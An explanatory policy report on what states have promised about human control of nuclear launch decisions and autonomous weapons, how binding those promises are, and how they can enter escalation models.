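# Human control of nuclear and autonomous weapons: what states have promised, whether it can be checked, and what it can support in models of escalation

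## What is human control of weapons, and what is an escalation model?

Human control of a weapon means that a responsible person can understand a use of force, decide on it, and stop or change it. Several governments have promised to keep such control over nuclear weapons. They have made looser promises about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The promises range from statutes to statements made at summits. Diplomats, soldiers, and people who build escalation models all use them. An escalation model is a formal or simulated account of how a crisis between states grows and how likely it is to end in nuclear war.

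A modeller has to decide how to treat the chance that a machine launches a nuclear weapon without a human decision. There are no recorded launches of this kind from which to estimate it. One could argue that the chance is zero, or small enough to leave out, because states have committed themselves to human decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a qualitative version of this argument. Its reasons include a US statute, a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, and technical barriers such as the lack of training data on nuclear wars. The essay concedes that laws can change or be ignored, and ultimately relies on the claim that nuclear use will always be a political decision. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, instead described machine launch as a scenario that governments find easy to disavow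 but have made no formal commitments to renounce. Judging between these accounts requires knowing what counts as a commitment and which steps towards a launch a person controls.

### One nuclear decision

The American chain is unusually well documented. The case that leaves the least time is one in which Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States and the president considers retaliating before they land. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives a timeline for this case, counted from the Russian launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) adds detail from interviews, including one with a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces.

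In the sensor step, about a minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and pass the data to the ground. By minute four, warning teams at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, must report their initial confidence that the threat is real: none, medium or high. At medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. Around minute nine, the head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options for a reply. In Blair's timeline that briefing lasts about a minute, and the other advisers only listen unless the president asks for their views. Ground radars, which provide a check on the satellites because they work on a different physical principle, detect the missiles between minutes ten and fifteen, so a president in a hurry could decide before the radars have reported.

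The president alone decides whether to launch, and experts cited by Knight-Boyle estimate that he has less than ten minutes to do so. Officers at the Pentagon's command centre then authenticate the order by asking for a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit", which proves only that the caller is the president. To transmit the order, the officers turn it into an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters and broadcast it with the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes in their own safes, enter the number of the strike plan and turn their keys. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, but only two crews need to turn their keys for the missiles to launch. The missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just before the first Russian warheads arrive, and nobody can call them back.

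When there is no incoming attack, the steps are much the same, but there is no deadline. Knight-Boyle's interviewees expected that officers who received an order without warning would ask questions and call in senior advisers before doing anything else.

Software can be used at every step, though it would replace the president only at the decision itself. Several steps have used it for decades. Satellites detect plumes automatically, and computers predict where the missiles will land. Machine learning could also help distinguish real attacks from false ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists extra time for leaders as a possible benefit of such systems. At the advice step, software can sort intelligence or present options, and analysts at IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, recommended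 better tools for presenting critical information to a president. At later steps, code machines, message formats and launch computers carry out choices that people have already made.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this uses AI today. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quoted the current head of Strategic Command, who in March 2026 called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. In the quoted statement, the commander does not say which steps use the software.

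A person early in the chain can matter as much as the leader in the middle of it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming American missiles, judged it false and did not report an attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles, and that Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for ignoring protocol. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a state could replace someone in his role with software and still keep a promise that only a human may order a launch, unless the promise also covered the steps that inform the order.

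### One attack by an autonomous weapon

The second chain is shorter: activation, search, selection, engagement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a near-future missile for air combat where communications have failed. Activation happens when a commander authorises the use of force and an operator fires the missile. The missile then switches on its seeker and searches with a computer vision algorithm. When the algorithm identifies an aircraft as a target, the missile steers into it. Software does everything after activation, and no one can override it.

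Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons in 2023, thinks the two decisions before launch involve enough human judgment. He compares the missile with existing radar-guided ones and says the only difference is a smarter seeker. The comparison holds for what happens after firing, since a commander cannot supervise many ordinary missiles either. It is less reassuring about target selection, because a smarter seeker lets a commander fire with a vaguer idea of what the missile will hit.

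The Pentagon also distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets, show them to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon in. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, only for the tanks to scatter before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the drones may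 then hunt the tanks one by one.

Weapons that can attack targets on their own have existed for decades. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many threats for a person to track. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters on its own.

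### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the chain stops at some step until that person acts. A person is *on the loop* when the chain continues unless that person stops it. When humans are *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop the action once the weapon is active. The American nuclear chain has people in the loop at the decision and at the launch keys. If the launch order instead went out at a fixed minute unless an officer cancelled it, that officer would be on the loop. With Horowitz's missile, humans are out of the loop once it is fired.

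The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three terms to Pentagon categories. A human is in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and out of the loop for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon counts even operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and attack targets without waiting for approval.

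The terms describe a person's place at a particular step, so they can mislead when the step isn't named. They also describe how a weapon is operated, which can change without any change to the hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, its chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each attack, which is in the loop. Horowitz would drop the loop vocabulary for conventional weapons because it suggests a constant supervision that ordinary missiles never had, though he accepts it for nuclear weapons. States have not agreed on the terms either. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found no shared understanding of "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" or "human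 control".

*Decision support* is software that filters data, makes predictions or recommends actions while a person keeps the formal decision. In the nuclear chain, it belongs at the sensor, warning and advice steps. *Delegation* gives a machine the authority to act without a person's approval at the time. Horowitz's commander delegates selection and engagement to a missile. The nuclear equivalent is an automated launch system, which a government could want for credibility as well as speed. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of public reactions to such systems, compares them to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, because a threat is more credible when the leader can no longer back down. In one of its experiments, automated threats added more than 13 percentage points to the perceived risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake. A government might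 consider that fear useful for coercing others.

### Kinds of promise

A commitment to human control can take at least five forms, which differ in whom they bind and how a government can get out of them.

| Form | Whom it binds | How it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that joined | It expires, or a party withdraws under its terms | New START, which limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces until February 2026 |
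| Domestic law | One state's own government | The legislature amends or repeals it | Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, on nuclear decisions |
| Executive or military directive | The officials and forces below whoever issued it | The issuer or a superior rewrites, waives or rescinds it | Directive 3000.09 |
| Political declaration | Nobody, in law | A government disowns it or stops acting on it | The 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI, with 58 endorsing states by late 2024 |
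| Spoken remark | Nobody | Someone contradicts or forgets it | A US Air Force official's commitment to "meaningful human control" |

The last example comes from Horowitz, who notes that the US government has consistently opposed that phrase. An official's remark may not even describe current policy.

Recent American practice shows how much the rows differ. Under President Biden, the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. That wording covered the steps before the decision, where Petrov worked. In June 2026, President Trump used one sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to rescind the memorandum behind the framework,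 along with its "associated guidance", which appears to have ended the ban. The new memorandum provides for a replacement policy and a classified annex, but its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Section 1638 remained in force because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. The withdrawal shows how easily a president can take back a promise of this kind, but it is not evidence that anyone has automated a launch.

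Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Congress cannot veto the new text, though by law the Pentagon must report and explain any change within 30 days. Even without changes, the directive lets the deputy secretary of defence waive its senior-level reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) found no treaty or other governance framework dedicated to AI in nuclear systems. The Biden–Xi understanding belongs with the political declarations, and the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls it a "nonbinding consensus". This probably explains why AI Frontiers and Perry World House seem to disagree. AI Frontiers counts a statute and a leaders' understanding as prohibitions, while Perry World House is presumably looking for obligations that one nuclear power owes another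 and finds none.

### What an escalation model is

The simplest escalation model has two steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that serious crises between nuclear powers occur at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years, and that one in a hundred leads to the use of nuclear weapons. The yearly risk of nuclear use is then 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or one in 500, which adds up to about 2% over a decade.

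Both inputs are *parameters*, numbers that the modeller supplies instead of calculating them within the model. The second is also a *conditional probability*, the chance of one event given that another has happened. Here, it is the chance of nuclear use once a crisis is under way, which is far higher than the chance on an ordinary day.

Promises of human control enter the model when the modeller splits that second number by route. Suppose the one in a hundred is the chance that a human leader orders nuclear use in a crisis. A machine route adds to that chance if the state has delegated launch authority to a machine by the time of the crisis and the machine then launches. With a 2% chance of delegation and a 5% chance of launch given delegation, the machine route adds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 per crisis, a tenth of the human figure. With a 20% chance of delegation, it adds 0.01, which doubles the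 total compared with the human route alone. A modeller who trusts the promise sets the chance of delegation to zero, which removes the machine route however likely the machine would be to launch.

The promise affects only that one factor. If faulty software produces a false warning and a president acts on it, the launch counts under the human route, so setting delegation to zero does not make it less likely. Under a proposal in War on the Rocks, which starts from a similar worry, states would go beyond promises of human oversight and set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch by any route.

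A state's *compliance probability* is the chance that it acts as it promised in the situation the model describes. This probability is also conditional. A government might keep humans in charge through decades of peace but hand authority to a machine in the week when it fears losing its leaders to a first strike, so the model should use the probability for that week.

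## What have states promised about human control of nuclear weapons?

The United States, Britain, France and China have publicly affirmed that humans will keep control over nuclear use as their armed forces adopt AI. The other five nuclear-armed states (Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) do not appear to have done so. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command and control, the UN General Assembly took note of the four states' statements and urged other governments to make similar ones.

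### The promises of 2022 to 2024

Britain, France and the United States made a joint promise in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Three months later the Pentagon put similar words into the Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an American administration's nuclear policy. Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima in November 2024, and Section 1638 became law a month later as part of the annual defence bill.

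| Promise | Operative words | Legal status | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by Britain, France and the United States, 29 July 2022 | The three will keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment | Warning and advice before the decision, the decision, and carrying it out |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 27 October 2022 | The United States will "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical ..." the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy, which a later administration can replace | The same steps, and also ending nuclear use |
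| Biden and Xi in Lima, 16 November 2024 | Both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political commitment, in each government's summary of the meeting | The decision |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act, 23 December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | US statute, worded as a statement of policy | Carrying out the decision, including the checking of orders and the working of the weapons |

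The word "informing" makes the two 2022 texts much broader than the Lima statement, because it arguably also covers people who, like Petrov, judge whether an attack is real.

Even the broader wording leaves a lot open. The three governments cannot have meant that a person performs every action that informs a decision, because satellites have detected missile launches automatically for decades. Presumably they meant that a person checks the results, but none of them appears to have published a list of the actions it considers critical. "Involvement" is also weak, since an officer who watches a screen but cannot change anything is still involved. It is also unclear whether the wording covers war planning, which none of the four texts mentions. A president chooses from options that planners prepared months or years earlier, and Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned in July 2026 that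 the speed of AI could endanger human oversight of the plans behind nuclear decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

Section 1638 is the only one of the four that is law. Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise certain safeguards, but attached no penalty. The safeguard most relevant to a machine launch concerns the execution of a president's decision, so it covers the officers who authenticate the order and turn the keys, but not the people who tell the president that missiles are on the way. Biden's 2024 framework did cover those people, until Trump rescinded the memorandum behind it in June 2026. The only remaining public American commitments on the steps before a president's decision are the two papers of 2022, both from a previous administration. Trump's government does not appear to have withdrawn the joint paper, but it has not made a point of repeating it.

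Section 1638 also applies only to AI, so it may not cover a launch system that runs on fixed rules without machine learning. The Lima statement does not have this gap, because the two presidents affirmed human control over the decision without specifying a type of machine, although they did so while discussing military AI.

American officials have treated the joint paper as a real commitment. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, called it "clear and strong" and invited China and Russia to make the same one. Xi made a narrower commitment six months later. Both the Chinese and American summaries of the Lima meeting included it, so neither government could later say that the other had made it up. Britain also made a separate promise in June 2022, when its defence ministry wrote that human political control of British nuclear weapons would continue at all times,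 however the armed forces used AI. The word "political" suggests that the ministry was thinking mainly of who gives the order.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

At a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on faster work towards military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A working channel could help in a nuclear crisis, for example if one side mistook strange behaviour by the other's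 software for an attack, but the reported outcomes include no promise about who or what may launch a weapon.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, did much of the preparation for these meetings. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This would be an exchange of methods for AI in general. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

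The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is super intelligence). He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

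Bessent's account is broader than the Lima statement in that a major military action could be a conventional attack, but it is otherwise looser. Human involvement is less than human control, and "major" is undefined, so either side could decide that a given strike was too small to count. Bessent also described SI as making the decisions, with humans taking part. In the reported remarks, he mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor the Lima statement. A nuclear launch would be a major military action on any reading, but because he did not mention the Lima statement, it is unclear whether Trump's government still stands by that older, stricter wording.

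The official Chinese account differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The statement covers all AI and does not mention military decisions. Xi proposed it, and Xinhua did not present it as an agreement between the two men. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

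Beijing's statements are therefore compatible with Bessent's account, but by early December China had not confirmed it and no agreed text had appeared. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The only public evidence for the specific promise is Bessent's summary of it on television, which may well be accurate. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same point. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, an obvious occasion to put something in writing.

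Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three issued a joint declaration. Its four points, given in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover UN reform, the supply of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. On nuclear war, the leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI or human control.

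Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used the phrase about nuclear war in 1985, and the five nuclear powers of the NPT repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called the new declaration symbolic and noted that the promised dialogue has no timetable. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply. The meeting was still a missed opportunity. The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers were in one room, and by Bessent's account Trump and Xi agreed that day on a rule about military AI, but they left it out of the declaration that Putin joined.

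### Russia and Perimeter

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. That implies a human decision, but it is not a promise about machines and does not settle whether a president may decide in advance and leave the rest to a system that acts later.

The Soviet Union built something close to such a system, called Perimeter or, more popularly, the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. It was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles could retaliate even if an American first strike had killed the leadership. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked, drawing on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions,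 such as flashes, shock waves in the ground and radiation, while the system checked whether it could still reach the military command in Moscow. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, the power to launch passed to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker. The officers could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

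Soviet designers also considered a version without the crew, in which the machine would have completed the whole sequence. According to Hoffman, they did not build it, because the leadership wanted people at the last step. So Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, kept a human in the loop. But the officers in the bunker would have had little information of their own, because the assessment would already have been made from sensor data and their superiors would presumably have been dead. Whether their part in the launch would count as "human control over the decision" depends on whether the decision was theirs or that of the leader who turned the system on, and the wording that Biden and Xi used does not make this clear.

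Not much is public about Perimeter today. Outsiders do not know whether Russia has modernised the sensors, added machine learning or changed the role of the crew. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that the system existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of the Security Council, reminded Trump of the Dead Hand in an online quarrel, and Trump responded the next day by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Medvedev did not explain how the system works, but he used it as a threat when other governments were asking for reassurance.

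### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Under India's official summary of its nuclear doctrine, published in January 2003, only the civilian political leadership may authorise nuclear retaliation. In Pakistan the decision belongs to the National Command Authority, a body of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister. Both arrangements put people in charge of the order, but they predate the current debate about AI and do not specify what software may do before the leaders meet. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly make a public promise about how it controls them.

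North Korea has gone in the opposite direction. A law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. Under the same law, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan made in advance. "Automatically" could mean that a machine launches the missiles, or that officers have standing orders to launch without asking anyone. The second seems likelier given what is publicly known of North Korean technology. In either case, Kim clearly wants anyone thinking of killing him to believe that the missiles would still be launched. That is presumably why North Korea has publicized an arrangement that other states might have hidden.

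### The vote in the General Assembly

The General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command and control in the autumn of 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico introduced a draft resolution on the subject, according to the United Nations library's entry.

In the first paragraph of the final text, the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are gone. The demand is broader than any of the four national and joint promises because it covers entire systems, whether or not they use AI. In the second paragraph, the Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems that include AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked them to report voluntarily on how they carry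 out those policies, without prejudice to national security. The Assembly used the rest of the text to call for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and to put the subject on the agenda for the session that began in September 2026.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 with 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. According to the United Nations account of the vote, the opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The resolution is not legally binding, even on the states that supported it.

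Three of the opponents had already promised most of what the first paragraph demands. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from a research school in Singapore, summarises the reasons that governments gave:

- France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command and control.
- Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves.
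- China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear powers.
- Pakistan thought that the text missed risks outside command systems, and that it ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

The Western objection describes the text accurately. The preamble mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament and its verification, and doesn't mention that better software could catch a false alarm or give a leader more time. That omission may not justify a vote against, since a government can believe in those benefits and still accept a demand for human oversight. The Russian objection would carry more weight if the nuclear powers had been discussing the subject seriously. They could discuss it in the dialogue promised in Shenzhen, although the leaders did not put AI on its agenda. Perry World House partly answers the claim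 that such talks come too early by arguing that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would govern systems that will still be taking shape for years.

RSIS's less charitable explanation is that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. For the United States, a vote on a related resolution about military AI in general lends some support to this. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved that resolution by 166 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against it after supporting a similar text in 2024, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. There is no comparable evidence for Britain and France. Neither was among the five opponents of the general resolution, so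 their objection seems to have been specific to nuclear weapons.

These votes indicate that the nuclear powers want to control the wording of any promise themselves. They are poor evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch, since Britain and France could vote against the resolution and still mean what they wrote in 2022. The preamble credits the 2022 language about "informing and executing" decisions to France and Britain but leaves out the United States, which had joined them in writing it. The drafters did not explain the omission.

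Many supporters of the resolution wanted it to go further. In explaining its vote, Zimbabwe (2025) called for "total and uncompromised human control" and insisted that its support was not a licence to use nuclear weapons. States that want to abolish nuclear weapons often worry that agreeing on rules for how humans should launch them could seem to accept their use.

### The treaty conferences of 2026

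Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty, and a final document needs consensus. A sentence on human control in the 2026 document would have been a joint political commitment by all five recognised nuclear powers (China, Russia and the three Western powers), made in front of nearly every other government. The conference ended in May without a final document. According to Perry World House, the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get agreement. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed, so the failure in 2026 probably had more to do with relations between the members than with their views on AI.

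Supporters of abolition have their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. None of its 75 parties has nuclear weapons. The parties held their first review conference in New York in the week ending 4 December 2026. At a forum beforehand, Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, warned that the speed of AI could give leaders less time to think and defuse a crisis. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Fausto also accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately.

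In their final declaration, the parties warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning systems could raise the risks of nuclear weapons, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026) reported that all nine of those states boycotted the conference. The appeal adds to the political pressure on them but does not commit them to anything new, because only governments without nuclear weapons agreed to it.

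### Is any of this a formal commitment?

Perry World House and AI Frontiers disagree partly over what counts as a "formal" commitment. Perry World House finds no formal commitments to renounce machine launch, and no nuclear-armed state has a treaty obligation to another to keep humans in control. But Section 1638, which AI Frontiers cites, is formal in the sense that it is a US statute, although Congress worded it as a policy.

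One legal argument for taking the public statements more seriously is that a state can sometimes bind itself under international law by making a public declaration. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done this when its president and ministers announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The promise was binding without a treaty or any other state's acceptance, because French officials had made it publicly and intended to be bound by it.

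The joint paper of 2022 is the best candidate for similar treatment because it is written and public, and the three governments used the word "will". But they also described their actions as a continuation of long-standing policy, which sounds more like a report on their own practice than a promise to others. Their votes in 2025 make it harder still to argue that they meant to take on an obligation, and a court would probably not find one.

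The case that the understandings between Washington and Beijing are binding is weaker. In 1986 the same court decided that a remark the president of Mali had made to a news agency during a border dispute with Burkina Faso did not bind his country, partly because the two states could easily have made a formal agreement. The United States and China could easily have made one too, since their leaders met three times in 2026. They affirmed a sentence in Lima and, if Bessent is right, a looser one in Shenzhen, but chose not to sign anything either time.

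Perry World House also uses the word "renounce", which makes its claim stronger than a point about treaties. A government can promise to keep humans in control of a decision without promising not to have a system that could remove them. It could build an automated launch system, test it and keep it switched off, and still keep the promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima. It would break that promise only when someone turned the system on, most likely during a crisis.

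## What have states promised about human control of autonomous weapons?

Governments have promised much less about autonomous weapons than about nuclear ones. Most accept that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. None of the large military powers appears to have promised that a person will approve each attack, and the United States has deliberately left that requirement out of its policy. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, agreed to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. They left open whether it will be legally binding.

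### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a 20-kilometre square for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar of a certain type. The commander has judged where, when and against what to use force. The drone then picks a particular radar and strikes it without anyone's approval. This drone counts as an autonomous weapon because a type of radar is not a "specific target group". The Pentagon can still field it if it reliably keeps to the area and period the commander intended, and breaks off or asks for more instructions when it can't. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous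 Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that human judgment in this sense requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a human in the loop.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. This argument has some merit, because a gun that defends a ship against missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate. An outsider would therefore struggle to show that the Pentagon had broken the rule, even if they knew exactly how a weapon worked.

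The more concrete safeguard is a review by senior officials. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the armed forces field it, they need a second round of approvals, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment triggers a new review. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

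- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that fire only at objects;
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

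The Phalanx gun fits the exemption for ship defence. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to police because it depends partly on how crews use a weapon. It covers homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that tactics and training make it likely that only the intended targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Two missiles with identical software could therefore be classified differently because their crews follow different procedures. A weapon must go through the review before commanders can use it outside its exemption, but a change in tactics is harder to see than a change in hardware.

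The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or any system that is not itself a weapon. Software that compiles a list of targets for officers to approve would normally be in that last group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the directive.

In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review. The weapon must still meet the rule on human judgment, but the officials who would have checked this no longer do so. Under the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of waivers. An earlier law requires a yearly report to the defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The public learns much less, as the Pentagon has been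 "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The directive promises that senior officials will examine an autonomous weapon before the armed forces get it, but it does not ban anything outright. When the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, Horowitz, then the official responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He added that it does not cover early research, including laboratory work and field experiments, Breaking Defense reported.

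### The overdue revision

The 90-day deadline in Trump's June 2026 memorandum passed on 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive, so the 2023 text remains the latest public statement of the policy.

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that that text revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it, and Horowitz attributed the reissue to a bureaucratic rule that directives come up for renewal every ten years. The memorandum replaces the ten-year cycle with an annual review and ties that review to the administration's policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A model of a war in the 2030s that relies on today's directive would have to assume that the directive's central rule survives several of these reviews.

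The US requirement for human judgment is probably still in force. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) said that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed it. But the Congressional Research Service updated its two papers on the subject in March and April and still described the requirement as current policy. A strategy memo can show that leaders care more about speed than about a rule without repealing the rule.

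Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, was more worried about the haste. In a letter about the revision, he asked how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident, which might lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. Drafts of the annual defence bill would give Congress more say. The House version instructs the Pentagon to consider a list of issues in its update, and the Senate version goes further. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the path to final passage as uncertain.

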